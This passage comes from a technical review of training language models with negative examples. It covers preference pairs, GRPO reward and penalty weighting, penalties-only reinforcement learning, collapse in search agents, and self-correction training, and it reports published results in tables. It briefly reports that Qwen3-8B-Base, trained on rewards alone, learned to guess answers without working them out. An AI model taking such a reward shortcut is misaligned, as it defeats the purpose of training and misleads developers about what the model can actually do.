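| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Borrowed, borrowed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Borrowed, own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, borrowed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three models, always gained more from its own pairs, while Phi-2 always did better with pairs from other sources. Zephyr did best when it started with pairs from other sources and then switched to its own. Sun and colleagues explain these results by describing two stages of training. In the first, a weak model needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, because its own samples rarely include a good one. In the second, a stronger model needs high-quality answers, which it can generate itself.

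Their control experiment supports this explanation over one based on ownership alone. They also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the UltraFeedback pairs. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs gave 13.5%, about the same as Zephyr's own pairs. In the second round, after training on UltraFeedback, they gave 29.3%, compared with 33.3% for Zephyr's own pairs and 23.8% for more UltraFeedback. Most of the advantage of Zephyr's own pairs over UltraFeedback therefore didn't depend on Zephyr having written the answers, though the remaining four points might.

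Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with the stored ones and switching to the model's answers once they win more often. This rule picked the better data in nearly every case in the table, but it doesn't guarantee a safe result. With a different preference loss, a round of training on its own pairs after a round on borrowed pairs cut Llama-3's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### Inserting errors on purpose

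With invented mistakes, a developer can choose how wrong the rejected answer is. In *SeaPO* (2025), Rao, Liao and colleagues had a model rewrite the preferred answers from UltraFeedback to include a factual or calculation error, a flaw in logic, or made-up information. They then trained the same model with KTO, using the originals as good answers and the rewrites as bad ones. The model wrote these errors itself, but on request, so it might not make them when answering normally.

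Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 64.3 on the study's tests before training, 65.7 after training with UltraFeedback's ordinary rejected answers, and 70.2 after training with the rewrites. But TruthfulQA counts twice in this average and accounts for much of the gain. Llama3-8B-Instruct's average rose from 57.3 to 60.9, but its scores on both mathematics tests and a reasoning test fell.

Rao and colleagues also asked for errors at four levels of severity, without specifying the type of error. A larger Qwen model scored samples of the rewritten answers for quality.

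| Severity of the errors | Quality of the rewritten answers | Average after training | GSM8K after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 64.3 | 72.5 |
| Minor | 7.30 | 66.4 | 64.4 |
| Moderate | 7.05 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| Major | 6.51 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| Critical | 3.46 | 64.4 | 62.1 |

Rejected answers with major errors worked best. Answers that were wrong almost throughout gave no overall benefit, and Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that a rejected answer must be good enough for the model to identify what is wrong with it. The squeezing effect may also contribute, because a model is unlikely to produce an answer that bad. An answer with one minor error is nearly identical to the good one, and such similar pairs are the most prone to likelihood displacement. Even with major errors, training left the model slightly worse at the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

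The source of the errors mattered less than one might expect. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 with errors inserted by a 72-billion-parameter model, slightly above the 70.2 it scored with errors from its own rewrites. With errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 66.4. Rao and colleagues didn't compare any of these with graded mistakes from the model's normal answers, so the study shows that invented errors can work, but not that they work better than natural ones.

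An image captioning experiment comes closer to that. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train a model to prefer human captions either to versions slightly altered by GPT-4 or to the model's own captions. The model's score for similarity to human captions was 136.8 before DPO, 137.2 after DPO with GPT-4's captions and 135.5 after DPO with its own. But the test was unfair to the model's own captions because, as with SPIN, no grader checked that they were wrong.

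*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compares two kinds of rejected answer for training a model to write like a particular Amazon book reviewer: real reviews by other customers and reviews generated by a language model. With DPO, the real reviews gave a word-overlap score of 0.360 and the generated ones 0.332. With two other methods, the generated reviews gave higher scores than the real ones, at 0.341 against 0.333 and 0.339 against 0.302. The other customers' reviews show what the model should avoid in this task, though they aren't mistakes in the ordinary sense.

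### Learning from two weaker models

The most striking evidence that a model doesn't need its own mistakes comes from pairs in which it wrote neither answer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. For every prompt, the preferred answer came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. No grader checked individual pairs. The larger Qwen model averaged 57.5, about the same as Tülu, and the smaller one averaged 45.8.

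| Preferred over rejected | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3's original preference data | 63.0 |

The original data relied on much stronger models, with GPT-4o as judge. Geng and colleagues matched its results using answers from weaker models. This worked because DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in each pair. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 63.9 to 56.1 when it was trained to imitate preferred answers from weaker models, but rose to 64.5 when DPO trained it to prefer those answers to even weaker ones.

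A toy experiment illustrates the mechanism with a small Llama model that initially wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond either example. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1.

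Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for logistic regression, where a model's accuracy depends on the angle between its parameters and the true direction. Suppose the better teacher has a component of 0.5 along the true direction and the worse one has 0.3. Moving the student towards the first and away from the second moves it 0.2 in the true direction, even if its component is already 0.8. The teachers' errors also move it perpendicular to the true direction. In high dimensions these errors rarely line up with the student's, but training reinforces any that do. Language models trained on similar text could share more errors than the theorem assumes.

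To see how much better the preferred answers should be than the rejected ones, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on pairs from all 21 combinations of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance improved as the gap between the two ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Two combinations made Tülu worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers, and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. Training made both answers less likely, and they suspect this did harm because even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own.

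### What a model's own mistakes add

If a model can learn this much from other models' mistakes, the remaining advantage of using its own is mainly that the penalty is better targeted. It applies to outputs the model has a non-negligible probability of producing, so it removes errors the model would make. It also applies in the contexts where the model makes them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that some failures arise only after text the model has written itself, and that training on a fixed set of pairs may leave them almost unchanged. For example, a model that often loses track of a calculation after its own untidy first line may never see that line in another model's solution.

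An answer isn't worth penalising just because the model wrote it. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs that matched its own answers with those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Training it to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to reject them lowered the score to 63.2. A model's own answers are useful as negative examples when a grader has found a real fault in them and the preferred answers clearly lack that fault. A strong model can often supply both answers in a pair, but a weak one may do better to start with pairs written by other models, as Zephyr did.

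### Why stored mistakes go stale

As a model changes during training, one of its own stored mistakes can become an answer it would no longer give. In the four-token example, the first three penalties on A cut its probability to 0.04. A fourth raises B's probability from 0.75 to 0.86, but less than a third of that gain comes from A, and the rest comes from C and D.

This does no harm if B is right. If D is right, the four updates have cut the correct token's probability from 0.05 to 0.02 and replaced one error with another. The stored example doesn't show the new error, but fresh samples would have shown it after the first update, when B was already the most common answer.

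With a small β, the DPO weight fades slowly as a pair goes stale. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a second round on borrowed pairs raised Llama-3's win rate by only 0.1 points, while a round on fresh pairs raised it by 12.8. Some reuse is still worthwhile because sampling takes a lot of compute. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO learned about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. They attribute this to PPO's safeguard against samples whose probability has changed too much. An imitation method without this safeguard improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more.

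Zhang and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on each rejected answer as it becomes less likely. They multiply its term in the DPO loss by

σ(average log-probability per token + 3)

When the answer's tokens have a typical probability of 0.37, the weight is 0.88. It falls to 0.50 at a probability of 0.05 and to 0.12 at 0.007. In the captioning experiment, a constant weight lowered the score only from 142.6 to 141.5. Training on every rejected caption, including those that had become extremely unlikely, lowered it to 137.4.

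## Reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) draws new negative examples throughout training. The model answers a batch of problems, a program checks each final answer, and the update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The updated model then answers the next batch. The checking programs sometimes reject good answers.

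### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, is a common algorithm for RLVR. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16. A right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

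The update weights every token in the answer by this advantage. With only two possible rewards, a right answer never gets a negative advantage, but a decent answer can get one when a reward model does the scoring. The size of the advantage depends on how many answers in the group are right.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
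| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare mistake on an easy problem is therefore penalised seven times as heavily as a common mistake on a hard one. In every group, the total weight on right answers equals the total weight on wrong ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as preference training between two groups of answers instead of two single answers.

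The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in an answer, so tokens in the same answer can have different advantages. GRPO uses less compute because it omits that network, but it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

### Separating the rewards from the penalties

Zhu and colleagues split the RLVR objective into two parts and trained models on each part alone. With a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, training on rewards alone maximises the total probability of right answers, and training on penalties alone minimises the total probability of wrong ones. For a single wrong token y, minimising p(y) with a step size η makes these changes:

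- the logit of y changes by −ηp(y)(1 − p(y))
- the logit of every other token v changes by +ηp(y)p(v)

This is the plain negative update multiplied by p(y). With a step size of 1, the logit of a token with probability 0.50 falls by 0.25. It falls by 0.09 at a probability of 0.10, and by about 0.01 at 0.01 or 0.99, so the penalty fades as the mistake becomes either rare or nearly certain.

The factor p(y) applies only to the average update, because it reflects how seldom the model samples a rare token. Zhu and colleagues' training loss divides the token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled, which cancels the factor. A rare token that is sampled in a wrong answer can therefore still receive nearly the full penalty in that batch.

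Rewards alone lower the probability of the other tokens. If B starts one correct solution and C starts another, rewarding B makes C less likely. Over many steps, the model concentrates on the solutions it already finds most often. A common way to counter this is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probabilities more evenly. Zhu and colleagues show that such a bonus lowers the probability of confident tokens even when they are right, and can raise that of implausible ones. A penalty instead redistributes probability according to how likely the tokens already are.

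### Training on wrong answers alone

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model gives c right answers in n samples, the usual estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% at every k. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 50% at Pass@1, but over 99% at Pass@8. Pass@k with a large k thus shows whether training has removed solutions that the model used to find occasionally.

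Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight answers per problem. In the penalties-only runs, every wrong answer got a score of −1, even when all eight answers to a problem were wrong, and right answers had no direct effect. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 256 sampled answers to each test problem.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@8 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
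|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 89.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Rewards alone | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties alone | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

Training with penalties alone nearly matched GRPO at Pass@1 and never scored below the untrained model. On MATH, most of the gain over the untrained model came at small k, and the two were level by k = 128. Training with rewards alone also improved Pass@1, but Zhu and colleagues report that the model fell below the untrained model beyond k = 8. On MATH, it was already below at k = 4. On AIME 2025, the rewards-only and untrained models stayed within a point of each other from k = 8 to k = 128. That test has only 30 problems, so the differences at Pass@256 amount to a few problems.

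The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a faster mode that skips this reasoning. Trained and tested in the faster mode, it reached 94.0% on MATH at Pass@1 with penalties alone and 93.9% with GRPO. Rewards alone didn't improve it and made it clearly worse on MATH. Before this training, the model already scored 94.5% in thinking mode, so the penalties seem to have made an existing ability available in the faster mode. That fits how the update works, since it can make a good alternative more likely only if the model already gives it some probability.

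Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined when they kept training on penalties alone for hundreds of steps. They prevented this by adding the rewards back at a tenth of their normal weight, which was enough to steer the model towards correct answers in a way that penalties can't. The resulting method, Weighted-REINFORCE, scored 76.6% on MATH at Pass@1 and 96.7% at Pass@256.

### When penalties alone fail

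How well penalties alone work depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They trained the models separately on mathematics and on SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles that both models almost always got wrong at first.

| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
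|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Rewards and penalties | 71.0% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Rewards alone | 70.3% | 24.8% | 35.7% | 13.0% |
| Penalties alone | 68.7% | 1.5% | 36.9% | 0.0% |

On the puzzles, training with penalties alone brought no improvement, while training with rewards alone brought large gains. If a model's likely alternatives are all wrong, penalising one wrong answer mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. With rewards, the model can learn to imitate even a single, rare right answer.

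The experiment's design may have made the failure more complete. DAPO, like GRPO, gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, so most wrong answers to these puzzles probably had no effect early in training. Zhu and colleagues had penalised wrong answers in such groups in full. Training with rewards alone had the same shortage of useful groups, but when only one answer in a group of eight is right, it has seven times the weight of each wrong one.

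Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties alone work when the model is already competent at the task, which they measure by Pass@k before training. The evidence is clear when competence is very high or very low, but less clear in between. They class Llama as poorly suited to mathematics, yet its mathematics performance improved slightly more with penalties alone than with rewards alone.

The original success of penalties alone may partly reflect memorised test problems, because it came from Qwen models tested on competition-style maths. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-7B, another model in that family, completed the rest word for word for 21% of the problems in MATH500 and 34% of those in AMC23, both sets of similar problems. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, however. On puzzles with newly defined arithmetic operations, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama could complete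 any of the text, but penalties alone still raised Llama's score from 60.4% to 67.2%. Rewards alone raised it to 69.2%, and the two together raised it to 76.0%.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating the larger R1 model. Training it only on right answers or only on wrong ones lowered its scores, and they fell further as training continued, while training on both improved them steadily. Competence before training is therefore not enough to make training on one kind of answer work. The length of the run may matter too, given the late decline that Zhu and colleagues observed.

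The other two models in the study behaved differently. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either half alone, though less than with both, and with penalties alone its Pass@32 only matched that of DAPO. Qwen3-8B-Base failed with either half alone. With rewards alone, its score dropped sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without working them out. With penalties alone, its score fluctuated without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues attribute this to repeatedly moving probability away from likely tokens, which gradually makes irrelevant ones more likely.

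They also varied the relative weight of right and wrong answers when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones, relative to ordinary DAPO, produced the best validation scores. More weight on right answers sped up early progress but reduced the variety of the model's answers, while much more weight on wrong answers slowed learning.

A further refinement gives extra weight early in training to the most likely tokens in wrong answers and the least likely tokens in right ones, then gradually removes that extra weight. On five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.3% with DAPO, 37.4% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 40.4% with this method. The gain came from two changes at once, so these results don't show how much the heavier penalties on likely tokens in wrong answers contributed.

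### Right steps in wrong answers

A wrong solution may contain nine sound steps and one mistake. GRPO gives all ten steps the same negative advantage because the checker evaluates only the final answer. The sound steps also occur in right answers, where they earn a reward that offsets some of the penalty.

Suppose four of eight answers are right, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all eight start with the same correct equation, the rewards and penalties on it cancel. If the equation occurs in all four right answers but only two of the wrong ones, its total is +2. In general, a step has a positive total when it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. With enough samples, GRPO can therefore identify which steps to penalise by comparing answers. With only eight, chance can strongly affect the totals. For example, a valid method that happens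 to occur in one right answer and three wrong ones has a total of −2.

The cancellation also fails when similar steps appear in different contexts. Deng and colleagues measured this in small Qwen and DeepSeek models. For each mathematics problem, they started from the original model, applied a single GRPO update to eight answers, and checked whether the right answers had become more likely. Some had hardly gained probability, and others had lost it. When they repeated the update without the penalties, many of the same answers gained several times as much. This effect of the penalties is the GRPO counterpart of likelihood displacement in DPO, and it occurs even though every penalised answer is freshly sampled from the model.

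The problems with the smallest gains often had wrong answers that were nearly right. In one case, the answer was right but in a format the checker didn't accept. Penalising these answers in full also penalised much of what they shared with the right answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 1.3% lower on average when trained on rewards alone, without penalties, than when trained with GRPO. A larger rise in the probability of a few sampled solutions doesn't necessarily make a model better at solving new problems. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens most likely to lower the probability of right answers. They identified them by comparing the model's hidden vectors and prediction errors at each token of a wrong answer with those in the right answers from the same group. Many of these tokens were important reasoning steps. This method outperformed GRPO on models with 0.5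 to 3 billion parameters.

### Collapse in search agents

The same problem can build up until training fails. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer factual questions by writing search queries, reading the results and then either searching again or answering. GRPO often improves these models for a while before their performance suddenly collapses.

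In a run with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of right answers stayed flat at first while the rewards rose. Between about steps 60 and 120 it declined slowly, though the rewards kept rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the updates became enormous and training collapsed. A developer who watched only the rewards would have noticed the problem late.

Many of the penalised answers began with a correct search. The researchers counted the first search in a wrong answer as correct if it found the same documents as a search in a right answer. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers had a correct first search. The model had learned to search properly, but training still penalised the search whenever the model misread the results or drew the wrong conclusion. The probability of the first search fell faster than the probability of the next action, and the model eventually wrote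 nonsense in place of queries.

The acceleration occurs partly because the penalty pushes harder on a sampled token as the token becomes less likely, so each unjustified penalty makes the next one stronger. Text returned by the search engine makes this worse because it is unlike the model's own writing and lowers the probability of whatever the model writes next.

Other researchers have blamed the collapse on small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. The best evidence for displacement as the cause is that adding a term to the loss stabilised training. The term acts only when the probability of a whole action, such as a search query, has fallen, and then only on the tokens responsible. With it, average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks were higher than with GRPO by a relative 45.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1%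 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Because ordinary GRPO tends to collapse in this setting, part of this improvement comes from avoiding the collapse.

### Groups with no right answer

When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO has no right answer to compare them with, so the model learns nothing from them. This is common on hard problems. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a run with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 16 answers per problem in which nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% at the end.

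Their method, LENS, penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. It measures confidence by the typical probability m of a token in the answer, calculated as a geometric mean. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with its length, so using that instead would leave most long answers with almost no penalty. In an all-wrong group of G answers, each answer gets the reward

−(1/G) × m / (D − m)

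where D is twice the largest m in the group. LENS then subtracts the group's average and multiplies the result by 0.25.

For example, suppose a group has four wrong answers with typical token probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their rewards are −0.25, −0.19, −0.15 and −0.11. After the average is subtracted, they become −0.07, −0.02, +0.03 and +0.06. The two most confident answers lose probability, but the other two gain it, although they are also wrong. The method therefore spreads the model's guesses more widely, so that a later sample might be right. It cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones. The updates are also very small. After the final multiplication, they are at most 0.02 in this example, compared with 0.38 for each wrong answer in a GRPO group with one right answer out of eight.

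On MATH, over two runs, LENS raised Llama's Pass@1 from 54.1% to 56.6% and its Pass@16 from 72.7% to 75.3%. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Pass@1 rose from 67.1% to 68.6% and Pass@16 from 82.7% to 84.4%. LENS also adjusts the penalties in mixed groups, but Feng and colleagues report that the change to all-wrong groups helps by itself. The gains were larger on harder problems, where all-wrong groups are most common.

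### Sparing what right and wrong answers share

When a group does contain right answers, a program can use them to decide which parts of the wrong ones to spare from the penalty. *ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the effect of one token's update on another. In the model's output layer, this effect is the similarity of the prediction errors at the two tokens multiplied by the similarity of their hidden vectors. ResRL estimates only the second similarity, which avoids computing a separate gradient for every token.

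For each problem, the method collects hidden vectors from the right answers and finds the 64 directions in which they vary most. It then splits the hidden vector x of each token in a wrong answer into a part Px that lies along these directions and a remainder. The size of the remainder is

R = |x − Px|² / d

where d is the number of entries in the vector. A small R means that the token resembles something in the right answers, so its penalty shrinks. Tokens with the largest R in the group keep the full penalty. Right answers have a tenth of their usual weight, as in Weighted-REINFORCE.

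The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| GRPO | 35.9% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 47.5% | 52.1% | 61.9% |
| ResRL | 48.6% | 57.0% | 64.7% |

The comparison with Weighted-REINFORCE is the most informative, because it and ResRL give right answers the same low weight. Lin and colleagues report a 9.4% relative gain over Weighted-REINFORCE for the 4-billion-parameter model, or 4.9 points. But on MATH500, this model scored 77.8% both before and after training with ResRL, while GRPO raised its score to 79.9%. ResRL also helped on tasks with many steps. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ResRL completed 86.7% of tasks, compared with 74.8% after GRPO and 80.4% after PPO.

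The method works poorly with too few or too many directions. With only 8, it penalised too many tokens that also appear in right answers, and with 128 or more, it spared too many bad tokens and training became erratic. As with Self-Contrast's filter, similarity is an imperfect guide to correctness, so the method could spare a one-digit error or fully penalise a sound but unusual approach.

### Penalties over a whole training run

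Over a whole training run, rewards and penalties interact. To see whether the penalties steadily lead a model towards the answers it gives at the end, Wang and colleagues used a method they call endpoint probing. At each saved version of the model, they computed

δ = ∇L(end) · ∇L(part)

L(end) is the imitation loss on the final answers, and L(part) is the part of the training loss under study. δ is positive when a small step on that part makes the final answers more likely, and negative when it makes them less likely. Because gradients add up, the rewards and penalties in the same update can have separate scores. When the researchers took actual steps with the full DPO and PPO losses, the changes closely matched the scores.

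With negative preference optimization, which uses only penalties, the scores stayed positive. This suggests that the penalties steered the model towards stable targets that nobody had specified. The finding supports Zhu and colleagues' explanation of their results, but it doesn't test their method directly, because the list of unwanted answers was fixed, while in RLVR the wrong answers change as the model does.

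In DPO, the role of the penalties depended on the prompts and the stage of training. On new prompts from the same dataset, the preferred answers had most of the influence on the model. On related prompts from a different dataset, the preferred answers had more influence early in training, while the penalties pushed in the opposite direction. Later, the roles reversed. This happened with both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Penalties may therefore help the effects of DPO carry over to unfamiliar prompts.

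A push away from the final answers isn't necessarily harmful. Wang and colleagues removed the penalties early in DPO training and, in a separate run, the positive part late in training, each at a stage when its score was negative. Both changes lowered the model's win rate. At each stage, the part that seemed to work against the outcome was apparently keeping the other from going too far.

In PPO and GRPO, the penalties kept offsetting the rewards. In PPO, the penalties were slightly larger, so the total score was just below zero. In GRPO training on software tool calls, the total fluctuated around zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that penalties sustain exploration by stopping the model from settling too soon on the answers it currently favours. This interpretation is consistent with the greater variety seen in models trained on penalties alone.

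The researchers acknowledge that the scores don't prove that the model explores usefully. The blame problem could produce the same pattern. If wrong answers share most of their steps with the answers the model eventually gives, penalising the wrong answers will also push the model away from the ones it eventually gives, whether or not it finds anything better.

Wang and colleagues varied the strength of penalties during training to test whether timing matters in practice. In DPO, they gradually shifted the weight from the preferred answers to the penalties. In PPO and GRPO, they tried weakening the penalties at intervals and scaling them by a constant. For GRPO only, they also tried strengthening the penalties as more groups became entirely right. Averaged over three runs, the adjusted versions scored higher than the standard ones on tests of conversation, mathematics and tool use, but they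 also had an extra setting to tune.

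## Training a model to correct its own mistakes

Self-correction training also uses a model's mistakes, but it rewards the model for fixing a wrong answer, whereas a negative update makes that answer less likely. The developer gives the model the problem and its wrong answer, usually with an instruction to look for errors, and samples a second answer, which the grader scores.

| | Making the mistake less likely | Training the model to correct it |
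|---|---|---|
| Input | The problem | The problem and the wrong answer |
| Output that the grader scores | The wrong answer | The second answer |
| What training changes | How often the model makes the mistake | What the model writes after making it |
| Ability after training | Better first answers | A second attempt that may repair the first |

In its simplest form, self-correction training changes the probability of the wrong answer only indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the answer and its correction. Failed corrections can still be used as negative examples, and many methods also train the model's first answer.

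A second attempt helps only if the model repairs more answers than it spoils. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong ones that the model repairs, and b the share of right ones that it spoils. The final accuracy is then

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and then fixes 30% of its errors, its accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, but that gain disappears if it also changes one in 30 of its correct answers to wrong ones.

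### Self-review without training

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether prompting alone was enough for a model to correct its own mistakes. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. It got no outside feedback on whether its answers were right. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

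| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with an incorrect one than the reverse.

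Earlier studies had reported gains from self-review, but they used the known right answer to decide when to stop, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA this way. Each question has five options, so following each wrong first answer with up to two random guesses among the remaining options would have reached about 88%.

Reviewing answers also takes computation that a developer could use to generate more independent answers. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

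Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested self-review on newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that it raised the pooled score on every benchmark. It helped most on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, removing about two thirds of the errors on average. Solutions to these problems are easy to check, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of them. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 13.25%. The study didn't compare self-review with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation, so extra computation may explain some of the gains.

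### Why imitating corrections falls short

An obvious way to improve on prompting is to train the model to imitate successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now very old. One dataset, built with a method called STaR, contained revisions where the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another paired the model's wrong answers with right ones. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes.

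They compared these methods with SCoRe, their own reinforcement learning method. The table gives results on MATH. The last two columns are shares of all problems, so the second answer's accuracy equals the first's plus the repaired share minus the spoiled share.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
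| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

One problem with imitation is that the recorded mistakes come from the model before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. As training on paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting the original model's mistakes, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its current ones. Stored negative examples in preference learning become outdated for the same reason.

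The model also learned from imitation training to leave its answers essentially unchanged, often repeating the first one word for word. In one case, it never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse.

Training on fresh samples fixes the mismatch, but the model still copies its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, copying a correct first answer earns the same reward as correcting a wrong one, so the reward doesn't favor learning to correct mistakes.

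### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second answer and strongly penalises first answers that drift from what the original model would write. The model can't increase its reward by improving its first answer and copying it, so it has to learn to write a better second one.

The second stage rewards both answers. Each earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second also receives a bonus:

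10 × (r₂ − r₁)

The model gets a reward of 11 when its second answer corrects a wrong first answer, 1 when both answers are right, 0 when both are wrong, and −10 when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe was 4.4 points more accurate on its second answers than on its first, whereas the original model was 11.2 points less accurate after reviewing its own answers. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The trained model had fewer wrong first answers to correct, but it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% before training.

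Repairs mattered more in programming. After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 52.4% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. The share of its programs that it repaired rose from 7.9% before training to 15.2% after, and the share it broke fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

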